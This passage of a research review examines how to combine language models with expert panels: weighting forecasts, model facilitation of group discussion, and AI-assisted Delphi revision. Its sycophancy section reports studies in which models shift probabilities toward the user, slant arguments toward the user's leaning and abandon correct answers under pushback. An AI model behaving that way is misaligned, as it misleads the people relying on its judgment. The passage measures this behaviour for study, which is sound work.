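Finding the right weights for human and model judgments is difficult in a new subject. Byun and Wilder ask when a decision maker can be sure of gaining from a model without knowing exactly how accurate it is. They assume that the decision maker knows how accurate the human judgments are and how closely the model's answers match those judgments, which is easy to check. They also assume some minimum relationship between the model's answers and the truth.

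If the model's errors tend to go in the opposite direction from the person's, or are unrelated to them, even a small relationship with the truth guarantees a gain from a cautious weight. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, there is a guarantee only if

c < d × h,

where c is the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors (a measure of how strongly they move together), d is the smallest plausible covariance between the model's answers and the truth, and h is the share of the variation in the human answers that is error. Suppose d is 0.5. If 30% of the variation in the human answers is error, c must be below 0.15. With better experts, for whom the share is 10%, it must be below 0.05. The better the panel, the more an organizer needs to know about the model before using it.

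Byun and Wilder compared human and model predictions on forecasting and social science questions and found that their errors were positively correlated, which is the difficult case for combining them. Telling models to focus on factors others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

Seed questions help the organizer decide how much weight to give the model, but the usual 20 give only a rough estimate of how strongly the panel's errors correlate with the model's. The organizer also has to estimate the spread of each set of errors from the same questions. A small fixed weight, such as counting the model as one more panelist, is therefore a reasonable choice. It gives up some of the possible gain but limits the damage if the model performs poorly.

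### What happens as models improve

Jeddi and colleagues (2026) found what they call an accuracy-correlation effect. As Peng and colleagues summarize it, more accurate models tend to make forecasts that correlate more strongly with those of human crowds. Forecasts that get closer to the truth also get closer to each other, so the higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean that better models have less to add to a panel.

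Agreement between a model's forecasts and a crowd's can't by itself show that the model is redundant. Suppose the true probabilities of a set of events have a standard deviation of 0.30 and the crowd's errors have a standard deviation of 0.15. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.30 and are unrelated to the crowd's, the two sets of forecasts correlate at 0.63. If the model improves until its errors have a standard deviation of 0.10, the correlation rises to 0.85, even though the errors are still unrelated. An organizer should therefore look at the correlation between errors.

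As models improve, human judgments can add less to the combination. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters on some tests, so the experts may often be the weaker source. Suppose the panel's errors have a spread of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.3 with the model's. If the model's errors have a spread of 0.20, the panel should get about 34% of the weight. If the model's spread falls to 0.10, the panel should get only about 4%, and including it lowers the spread of the combined errors only from 0.100 to 0.099. With this better model, the panel stops helping once the error correlation reaches 0.4, compared with 0.8 for the weaker model.

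The panel would be more useful if its errors were less correlated with the model's. With the same spreads and no correlation, the panel would get about 14% of the weight and lower the error to 0.093. An organizer with a very accurate model would therefore probably gain more from experts with unpublished data or direct experience of the system in question than from experts who draw on the same papers as the model.

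## Do models flatter panelists, and does it distort their judgment?

A model gives an expert a real second opinion only if it would give the same estimate to an expert with the opposite view, and a sycophantic model would not. The best models of 2026 change their probabilities only slightly to suit the user, but models in general still offer more arguments for the user's view than against it. In experiments, people became more certain they were right after talking to chatbots that had been instructed to agree with them. Results for ordinary chatbots are mixed, and in the broadest experiment these chatbots brought people with opposite leanings closer together.

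### Where sycophancy comes from

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then to imitate good example answers, and usually then to produce answers people prefer. In 2023, Perez and colleagues found that chatbots echoed their users' stated views. Sharma and colleagues found that both people and the models trained to predict human ratings often preferred a well-written flattering answer. Most researchers therefore blamed the last stage, preference training.

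In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They ran three sycophancy tests on each. In all nine comparisons, the model's sycophancy score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One model, SmolLM3, sided with the user's opinion 71% of the time after learning to predict text and 92% of the time after learning from example answers, and preference training left that figure unchanged. These models have only three to eight billion parameters, and the large companies may train theirs differently, so human approval could still matter more in the leading chatbots.

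Human ratings favor agreement, but not by much. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of ratings in which people chose between answers. The chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one more often than the reverse, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. This margin was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the margin was 23.4 points on the public site Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in a collection from raters in five countries. How much human ratings encourage flattery therefore seems to depend on who is rating and what they are judging.

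### How far current models bend

The most obvious danger for a panel is that a model will shift its probability toward the panelist's own. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a broader test of cheating by AI systems, measured this shift in nine current models. Each model gave probabilities for uncertain events, with and without being told what the user believed or had a financial interest in. The score is the model's shift toward the user as a percentage of the largest possible shift. For example, a model that answers 40% to a neutral question and 46% to a user who expects the event has moved 6 of the 60 available points, so it scores 10. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 9, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 16, and the most sycophantic model scored 35.

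Models also express probabilities in words, and *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) tested whether that wording shifts with the user's belief. The researchers wrote over 11,000 credulous and skeptical messages about 349 claims and removed any that contained new evidence. Two other models then judged how probable each claim sounded in the message and in the reply. The score is 100 times the slope of the reply's log-odds on the message's log-odds (ln(p ÷ (1 − p))). A score of 0 means the reply doesn't change with the user's belief, and 100 means it changes as much as the belief does. The table gives scores for August 2026, separately for users who asked a question and users who assigned a task, such as writing a report.

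| Model | Question | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

If a model would convey a 50% probability for a claim to a user who seemed undecided, then to a user who seemed 80% sure it would convey about 52% with a score of 7, 60% with a score of 28, and 73% with a score of 70. The rankings are fairly robust, but the sizes of the scores are approximate. Two models drafted the messages, and on questions, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher with one drafter's messages than with the other's.

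The increase on tasks matters for any model that drafts documents for a panel. Botas and colleagues give the example of a doctor who says that a patient's symptoms clearly indicate no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge. An organizer makes a similar request by asking a model to explain why the panel considers an attack unlikely. The model may write a good explanation without mentioning that the premise is doubtful.

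A model may also give up a correct answer when an expert objects. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes SycEval, a test in which users dispute a model's answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models, all now old, gave way in 58% of interactions, including some where the user was right. Objections that cited sources were the most likely to make a model abandon a correct answer, which is worrying because experts usually argue this way.

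When Yang and colleagues ran a version of SycEval on the final versions of their three small models, the models still switched from right to wrong answers at rates of 43 to 68%. The leading models may do much better, but these results can't show whether they do. The test is also imperfect. *FIGS* (2026) found that 9 of 40 responses flagged as giving way were valid corrections, while 37 milder failures, such as flattery or hedging around a correct answer, went unflagged.

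Softened criticism is harder to measure because a summary can select points that favor one side even when every sentence is true. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) provide the best evidence on this kind of selection in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They sent 60 standard messages, each describing a decision and which way the user was leaning, to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and there was no significant trend among models released since 2024.

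Some of this may be harmless, because many of the decisions were matters of preference, such as how much money to give a stranger. But a model can apparently keep its probability almost steady and still slant its arguments toward what the user wants to hear. The tests that produced low scores on probabilities covered mainly recent models, so they don't show how fast that problem has shrunk. Nobody seems to have measured whether models soften criticism when they summarize a real panel's comments.

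### What an agreeable model does to people

The best-known experiments on people tested flattery in personal conflicts rather than in forecasting. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed their behavior or did not. Those who read the endorsement rated themselves about 62% more "in the right" in one experiment and 43% more in the other. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in a live chat. The agreeable model, which endorsed users about as often as leading commercial chatbots do, raised that rating by about 25% and lowered their willingness to make amends by about 10%.

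Participants also trusted the agreeable models more. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), they rated agreeable and less agreeable models as equally objective. The experiments had no group without AI, so part of the difference could come from the less agreeable model making people doubt themselves. Feeling justified in a quarrel is also easier than becoming surer of an estimate that someone will later check.

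Political opinions are a little closer to expert judgment, since people state how certain they are of them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Some discussed topics such as gun control with a chatbot told to validate their views, others with one told to challenge them, and a control group chatted about cats and dogs. Iyer reports that the validating chatbot made opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme and people 4.04 points more certain, while the challenging one made opinions 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make opinions significantly more extreme.

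To separate praise from facts, the third experiment used some chatbots that gave facts and others that only agreed or disagreed (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). The changes in opinion came mainly from one-sided facts, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. For a panel, a polite but selective summary of the evidence is therefore more worrying than a compliment.

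Selective evidence can mislead even someone who reasons correctly from it. Suppose someone trying to discover a rule for number sequences thinks it is "consecutive even numbers", when any increasing sequence would fit. An assistant that supplies only more even numbers will seem to confirm the narrow rule. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) analyzes this mechanism and tests it with a rule-discovery task. Among 105 people who used a GPT model with its default behavior, confidence rose by 5.4 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation. When people instead saw random examples that fit the true rule, they had to account for sequences they had not expected.

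Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the most useful evidence against such distortion because it covered 30 decisions, including forecasts, and had a control group without AI. About 1,500 people said which way they were leaning, then made their decision with or without first chatting with a model. On average, 62% of the model's arguments supported the user's leaning. Even so, chatting with the model narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of its size without AI. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82% had expected the gap to widen. On questions with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations.

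This is probably because even a slanted adviser gives people information they had not considered. People may also allow for the slant if they are used to it. When the researchers told the model to be more supportive, 77% of its arguments favored the user's leaning, and the gap no longer shrank significantly, though it did not grow either. Chatting with the ordinary version also made people more confident in their decisions, which would harm a panel if its members' confidence rose faster than their accuracy.

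*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that people can notice sycophancy, trust the adviser anyway and still not act differently. Participants divided a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers. Participants rated the model as more sycophantic than the human advisers (by 0.63 standard deviations) and also more trustworthy (by 0.92). The model affirmed the participant's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

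Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences was significant. The researchers calculated that the data fit "no difference" between the two kinds of adviser about five times as well as a difference. For the model compared with no advice, the ratio was only 2.4, so a real effect remains possible. Experts estimating an unfamiliar quantity may also have less settled views than donors, who know roughly how generous they want to be.

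The model's own behavior in this study is more troubling for a panel. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the prize, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested giving an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Although advice about a gift should take the giver's wishes into account, a probability should not depend on who is asking. A model's estimate late in a conversation may differ considerably from the one it would have given at the start.

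### A private assistant for each panelist

Private assistants could make sycophancy a problem for the whole panel. Suppose a model would give a neutral user a probability p, and its score on Phan's test, written as a fraction, is s. If it shifts equally readily in both directions, it gives a believer p + s(1 − p) and a skeptic p − sp, so their answers differ by s whatever p is. With a score of 9, the answers would be 9 percentage points apart. With a score of 35 and a neutral answer of 40%, the believer would get 61% and the skeptic 26%. Each could then arrive at the discussion believing that an independent source had confirmed their view.

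A single assistant that answers the whole group can't give both experts the answer they want. It could still favor the chair or the majority, but everyone would see the same answer and could challenge it.

An assistant that knows its user well may flatter them more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages that invited unwarranted agreement. Adding a profile of the user just before the message increased this agreement by about seven percentage points. Earlier conversation containing personal details also increased it, even when the details belonged to someone else. Long analytical text slightly reduced it. An expert's everyday chatbot, with months of stored conversations, is therefore probably a poor choice for checking an estimate.

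Private flattery might also make the discussion harder. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the effect its title describes, and experts used to easy agreement may have less patience with colleagues who object.

No published experiment appears to have compared giving each member of an expert panel a private, flattering assistant with giving the panel a shared one. In the closest study, by Conlon and Schwardmann, participants all chatted privately but never met to discuss their decisions. The results suggest that ordinary sycophancy would not increase disagreement within a panel, and that stronger sycophancy would mostly cancel the benefit of advice. *Worse Together* (2026) finds that teams of AI agents, each serving a different user, do worse than a single coordinating agent. This is only a loose analogy, because those agents compete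 for shared resources and the study has no human panel. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that people may accept a group facilitator more readily than individual assistants, but it did not test flattery.

### Remedies with some evidence

The simplest remedy is to keep the panelist's view out of the prompt, as Everett and colleagues' trial with physicians also suggested. Phan and colleagues measure sycophancy as how much the user's view changes the model's answer, so a model that hasn't been given that view can't shift toward it. Experts can ask a neutral question in a new chat, with stored memory switched off, and record the answer before revealing their own estimate.

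An expert who wants a model to criticize an estimate can present it as someone else's. In *BASIL* (2025), Atwell, Heydari and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave when a view was attributed to the user, to a third party or to nobody. They expected a third party's view to move the model somewhat and the user's own view to move it further. A facilitator can similarly remove names and seniority from the panel's comments before a model summarizes them. Delphi already hides these details from the experts, so hiding them from the model takes little extra work. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research in which phrasing the user's input as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed how sycophantic models appeared.

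There is also some evidence for asking a model to argue against an expert's view. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people with opposite leanings moved closer together when the model gave a larger share of opposing arguments. In Rathje's experiments, a challenging chatbot made people less certain, though that is not always an improvement, because experts who were right would also become less sure. Participants also considered the challenging chatbot highly biased and the flattering one unbiased, so experts may dismiss a model that only argues against their view. That is another reason to ask for evidence on both sides, though a formally assigned devil's advocate has other purposes.

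Changing a model's tone or adding a warning label looks less promising. Cheng and colleagues found that agreeable replies had much the same effect on people whether the replies were warm or machine-like, and whether people thought they came from an AI or a person. They also found that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical, but Stanford University's account of this finding includes no figures.

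An organizer can also choose a less sycophantic model, since models differ widely. But a low score for deference on facts doesn't guarantee honest feedback on an expert's draft. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that the two may be separate problems that need separate remedies. Botas and colleagues add that a model that rarely changes its answers could score well by ignoring good evidence along with mere opinion. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) therefore tests its anti-sycophancy instructions with users who are right as well as users who are wrong. A panel could do the same with a few seed questions, disputing some of the model's correct answers without evidence and correcting some of its wrong ones with a reliable source. A suitable model should change only the wrong answers.

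## Can a language model facilitate a group of experts?

A facilitator gives no estimates, so a model could do this job well without being a good forecaster. The facilitator has to get people to share what they know and consider each other's reasons, without steering them toward an answer. In the most encouraging experiment, a model that hadn't been given the right answer raised the share of groups that agreed on it from 33% to 57%. A larger experiment with an older model found no improvement, and participants tended to like model facilitators whether or not decisions improved. Almost all of these participants were volunteers recruited and paid online, not experts, and they chose between options or divided money rather than giving probabilities.

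### Why groups fail to share what they know

Researchers often test facilitation with a hidden profile task, in which a group can find the right answer only if its members share facts that the others don't have. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) asked groups of five to choose a host city for a sporting event. There were ten facts about each city. Counting +1 for each positive fact and −1 for each negative one, the best city, Eldoron, scored 6 and its closest rival, Myloria, scored 2. But the researchers gave each member only some of the facts, which added up to 3 for Myloria and only 1 or 2 for Eldoron.

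Something similar can happen on an expert panel. An engineer may know how often a valve has failed, and a plant operator may know how often staff skip its inspection. Neither of them alone would think an accident likely.

Groups usually do badly at these tasks. People spend most of the discussion on facts that everyone already knows, and they prefer to mention facts that support their first choice. Quiet members may never share what only they know. Even when someone shares such a fact, the others tend to discount it if it contradicts what they already think.

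### A model that chooses when to speak

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (November 2026), Córdova and colleagues reported an experiment with 138 groups of three people. Each group had to pick the best of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as teaching or funding, rated average, good or exceptional, and the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. Everyone could see four of the attributes, and each member could see two more that the others couldn't.

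The software checked the group's chat for new messages every ten seconds. When it found one, GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 on how much each would help at that moment. The interventions were a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, and an argument against the choice the group was settling on. A summary scored higher when people were discussing several things at once, a nudge when someone had contributed little, and an argument when everyone agreed quickly without looking at alternatives. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote a message of fewer than 75 words. If anyone had written in the meantime, the software discarded the message and started over.

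A third of the groups had no facilitator. In another third, the facilitator messaged each member privately, and in the rest it sent the same messages to the whole group. Córdova and colleagues counted a decision as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. By this measure, 32.6% of groups without a facilitator were correct, compared with 56.5% of groups with each kind of facilitator (p = 0.022 for each). They also reported how much facilitation raised the odds of a unanimous vote for any candidate, and those figures imply the following breakdown.

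| Number of groups, out of 46 | No facilitator | Private messages | Shared messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous for a wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split vote | 23 | 9 | 8 |

The facilitator mainly made groups agree. Half of the groups without a facilitator voted unanimously, compared with just over 80% of the groups with one. Most of the extra agreement was on the best candidate, which is a gain for a committee that has to choose someone. But unanimous groups were right 65% of the time without a facilitator and 69% with one, so a unanimous vote was barely more reliable after facilitation. Some split groups may also have given the best candidate two of their three votes, in which case the gain would be smaller under majority voting.

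When a panel gives probabilities, disagreement among the experts is useful information about how uncertain the answer is. Experts in an IDEA study don't have to agree, so an organizer who uses a model to run the discussion should leave out any instruction to reach a consensus and shouldn't judge the model by how close the final estimates are.

The facilitator also had two advantages that are rare in practice. Its instructions listed which attributes each member had private information about, although not the candidates' ratings. It also counted each candidate's exceptional ratings in its summaries, which was exactly the rule for finding the best candidate. An organizer could partly reproduce the first advantage by asking experts beforehand which parts of the problem they know best. The second usually has no equivalent, because no simple count turns the evidence about an accident into its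 probability.

### Private or shared messages

Private and shared messages led to the same number of correct decisions, but perhaps for different reasons. With shared messages, groups revealed an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.9 with private messages and 1.7 without a facilitator. Private messages roughly halved how often people repeated facts everyone already had, after adjusting for the amount of discussion.

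Córdova and colleagues also counted the members of each group who had seen enough facts by the end to justify choosing the best candidate. At least two members had seen enough in 9 of the 15 groups that chose correctly without a facilitator, 11 of the 26 that did so with private messages and 16 of the 26 that did so with shared ones. So most of the extra correct decisions with private messages came from groups in which at most one member had good grounds for the choice and the others went along. These numbers are small, but they are a reason to prefer shared messages for an expert panel, where the organizer wants each expert's final estimate to reflect the evidence and not just a colleague's persuasiveness.

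Participants preferred shared messages too, rating them significantly better on seven of eight questions. Some who got private messages disliked that the model "had different responses for every group member". Shared messages are also easier to check for mistakes, since everyone sees them.

### More facts but no better decisions

Alsobay and colleagues ran the larger experiment, with 1,475 people in 281 groups. Some groups had no facilitator, and some saw only a message at the start that encouraged them to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either GPT-4o or an untrained sixth participant. The basic instructions for both were to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of the pros and cons. GPT-4o wrote to the group every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

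The model was good at getting people to speak. Its groups mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator, and about 2.5 more than groups with a human one. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the model's groups, compared with 47% of groups with a human facilitator and 39% of those with none. One likely reason is that the model addressed individuals by name in 68% of its messages, while human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs.

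The decisions did not improve. Eldoron was chosen by 23% of the groups with the model as facilitator, compared with 30% of those with a human facilitator, 31% of those with none and 21% of those that saw only the opening message. Chance could explain these differences. With 70 groups in each condition, the results are compatible with the model's groups doing anything from about 23 percentage points worse than groups with no facilitator to about 6 points better. That is good evidence against a gain as large as the 24 points in the professorship experiment, at least for this facilitator and task.

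The groups mainly struggled to use the facts they had. In 63% of the groups the model facilitated, members mentioned enough facts for Eldoron to win on a simple count of pros and cons, but most of these groups must have chosen another city. Facts about Myloria, which everyone favored at the start, were more closely related to the final choice than facts about the other cities. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that a facilitator could alternate between collecting information and giving people time to think about it, or have the group rank the options in stages. Structured expert judgment already does some of this by having experts study the evidence alone and write down their reasons.

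### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiments differed in so many ways that it's impossible to say which difference mattered.

| | Córdova and colleagues | Alsobay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | 3 | 5 |
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
| When it wrote | When it judged that a message would help | Every 90 seconds and on request |
| Objections to the group's choice | Yes | No |
| First preferences | Each member favored a different option | All members favored the same wrong option |
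| Correct decision | All members chose the best option | A majority chose the best option |

The members' first preferences seem to matter a lot. In the professorship task, one member's information already pointed to the best candidate, so the group could succeed by following that person. In the city task, the group could succeed only if everyone gave up their first choice. Experts who have all read the same papers may be more like the city group, and such panels most need help. The professorship experiment should therefore be repeated with groups in which every member starts out preferring the wrong candidate.

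The newer model and its better timing may also have helped, but message length probably didn't. GPT-4o's messages averaged 79 words, close to the 75-word limit in the other experiment. It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the summaries, the nudges or the objections, because the facilitated groups could receive all three.

Neither experiment used trained human facilitators, so the results can't show whether a model could replace a good one. Trained facilitators typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day in the United States, and for many small panels the realistic alternative to a model is an untrained colleague or no facilitator.

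### What people like about a model facilitator

Participants' approval of a facilitator is a poor guide to whether it helps. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people in groups of three divide real donations among charities. Each person proposed a division, discussed it with the group for five minutes and then proposed another. In the main study, each group discussed one set of charities without a facilitator, one with a model that mostly summarized, and one with a model that monitored the discussion for problems such as people agreeing without giving reasons.

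Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, but the median group already scored about 91 out of 100 for agreement after its first discussion, which left little room for improvement. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. In the transcripts, though, participation was about as unequal as before, and people wrote slightly fewer messages (14 per discussion instead of 15). In a smaller study of different models, GPT-5 mini wrote nearly six times as many words as the three people put together, and participants liked it better than a model that wrote less.

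The facilitators also changed where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting facilitator than without one, and 3.8 points less with the summarizing one. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but the p-values were below 0.001, so the differences are unlikely to be a chance result of testing nine charities. The researchers suspect from reading the transcripts that the models turned unusual proposals into anchors by repeating them.

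This is a serious problem for a panel that gives numerical estimates. If a facilitator says "one of you suggested 60%", that figure gets more attention than the others, even though the facilitator has added no opinion. It would be safer to show all the estimates together, as Delphi and IDEA do, and have the model summarize only the reasons.

A facilitator that says less may be more pleasant to work with. For *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) recorded 432 conversations in which a model facilitated using instructions people had written for each task. A second model drafted general rules for facilitating from the transcripts and the participants' feedback. It then revised them repeatedly, while a third model judged whether each new version would have produced better responses than the last. Many of the 53 final rules concern when to stay silent, such as while people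 are exchanging messages quickly or when one member has just asked another a question. The rules also favor asking questions over suggesting numerical templates, which could anchor the group.

In 462 new conversations, a facilitator with these rules used 29% fewer words, and participants' ratings of friction and anger fell from 1.60 to 1.42 on a five-point scale. The evidence is weaker for Liu and colleagues' conclusion that it preserved the groups' results. All the measured outcomes got slightly worse, though none significantly. In a negotiation task, for example, the share of groups that agreed on a valid division of money fell from 84.6% to 76.8%, and the data are compatible with a true loss of up to about 17 percentage points. The comparison was also between two separate studies rather than randomly assigned groups, and participants in the second study started with lower expectations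 of AI facilitators.

### Revising statements between rounds

Facilitators of Delphi panels do much of their work in writing. In medical Delphi studies, experts often rate how far they agree with a list of statements, and the organizers reword the ones that too few experts accept. *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* (Nello, Tedone et al., 2026) tested whether a model could do the rewording, and is one of the few studies with real panelists. Fifty clinicians, researchers and patient representatives rated 28 statements about RNA-based medicines, and a statement passed if at least 75% of those who rated it agreed.

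The researchers randomly assigned 25 panelists to each of two groups. In one group, people reworded the failed statements after the first round. In the other, a model-based system collected references the panelists had mentioned, summarized the supporting documents and found the relevant passages. It then drafted new versions of the statements, with citations and a list of changes. Two researchers checked the references, summaries and drafts, and could edit the wording before the panelists saw it.

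| Statements that passed, out of 28 | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| People revised | 20 | 26 |
| AI-assisted revision | 13 | 24 |

Nello and colleagues emphasize that the AI-assisted group improved more, but that group also started with more failed statements. Revision recovered 11 of its 15 failures (73%) and 6 of the other group's 8 (75%), so the two methods did about equally well. The groups already differed by seven failed statements before revision, so the final difference of two means very little.

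It isn't clear how much the rewording helped in either group, because no panelists rated the failed statements again without changes. A statement just below the threshold can pass the second time by luck. One of the successes went from 7 to 12 approvals out of 16 (75%) and would have failed with one vote fewer. The researchers say the system substantially reduced manual work, but they did not measure time or cost.

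Experts may also approve a statement more readily because it has become vaguer, and this is more likely when a model is told to produce wording that the panel will accept. On panels that estimate quantities, a new wording may change what the experts are estimating, as may have happened with RAND's question about personality-changing drugs. For such panels, the list of changes is probably the most useful part of this system, because it lets the experts check whether they are still answering the same question.

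### Drafting the questions

A model could also write the questions before the panel starts. Adler (2025) reports in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions* that Good Judgment asked four chatbots for questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. ChatGPT tended to write questions about United Nations action, although Russia can veto Security Council proposals. Gemini wrote questions that could be settled only if exact casualty figures were available. Claude wrote a question about whether sanctions would change by 50% but didn't specify how to measure them. Grok often wrote questions that nobody could settle until long after the war.

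Adler leads the team that writes Good Judgment's questions, so he has an interest in the result, and he doesn't say how many of the drafts were bad. But the mistakes are easy to recognize, and any of them could ruin an elicitation.

At about the same time, a system with several checks did much better. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave models news articles and company forecasts as starting points and had them search the web while drafting forecasting questions. Other models then checked every question for quality and ambiguity, and for whether someone could find the answer. Only 1,499 of 14,073 drafts remained after these checks and the removal of duplicates.

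A human forecaster checked 100 of the surviving questions after the events and judged that three had no valid answer. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate a failure rate of about 4%, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. The sample is small, and their uncertainty range (1.1 to 8.4%) includes the Metaculus rate. Outside forecasters who reviewed another sample accepted about 75% of the questions, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

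These results are compatible with Adler's, because his team judged chatbots' drafts directly, while Bosse's system threw away nearly nine in ten. A panel needs an answer to a particular question, such as the chance that a certain type of reactor will fail, so it can't replace that question with an easier one. The checks are still worth copying. An organizer can ask one model to draft the question and another to look for different ways of reading it, then ask a few experts what they think it means. In the ransomware study, this could have revealed the ambiguity in the question about the average ransom.

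Models may be most useful for writing seed questions, since an organizer can choose the ones that suit the panel's subject. Bosse's team found that models without web search sometimes wrote questions about events that had already been rescheduled, so a person should check the sources before the experts see the questions.

### Summaries and the Habermas Machine

The best-known attempt to have a model summarize a group's views is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), the system used Google DeepMind's model Chinchilla and the experiments ran in April and May 2023. Its design is still interesting, but its performance is weak evidence of how well current models would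 do.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how the system worked. People first wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted many possible group statements, for example 32. A second model predicted how each person would rank them, and the system used these predictions to simulate a ranked-choice election. The participants then ranked the leading statements themselves and criticized the winner, and the system used their criticisms to write a revised set. The simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed.

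*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time. People also found the machine's statements clearer and less biased, and their opinions moved closer together. But the machine was built to find statements that people would endorse, and their endorsement is not evidence that a statement is true.

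Its critics object to that goal on political grounds. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement a consensus-generating machine can produce. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that it overvalues agreement, keeps participation private, and reduces people to writing and rating opinions. Only the complaint about overvaluing agreement applies easily to expert panels, since a statement that every expert can accept may hide disagreement that a decision maker needs to know about. Delphi, by contrast, keeps participation private on purpose.

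Later papers propose different roles for the model. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and replying takes so much of their time. On an expert panel, this would mean replacing the experts with simulated ones. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports using models as facilitators, but argues that researchers should judge them by the quality of the deliberation rather than by user satisfaction, and should prevent false consensus.

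How fairly a model's summary treats minority views seems to depend on the system. The Habermas Machine's first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and its revised statements gave minorities somewhat more than proportional weight. Ordinary summaries do worse. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), models summarized 1,000 opinions on US tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI is changing people's lives. Every model represented people who considered themselves in the minority less well than everyone else.

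The views of a dozen experts are much easier to summarize than 1,000 opinions, but losing a lone dissenter's argument matters more in a panel that small. The organizer can ask each expert to check how the summary presents their reasons before it goes to the group. The organizer can also give the panel the full comments with names removed, as in Saeri and colleagues' study of AI risks. With so few experts, the comments take little time to read, so the summary can guide readers through them instead of replacing them.

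## Can a language model play devil's advocate?

When everyone on a panel agrees, facilitators have traditionally assigned someone to argue the other side. If a language model does this instead, no panelist has to risk their standing among colleagues, but there is little evidence that it improves a group's judgment. In the main experiment, a model helped groups slightly when it argued against another AI's prediction, and had no clear effect when it argued against the group's own view. In groups where one junior member faced three powerful seniors, a model's objections made people more satisfied, but the seniors' view still usually prevailed. None of these experiments measured probability estimates.

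### Assigned and sincere dissent

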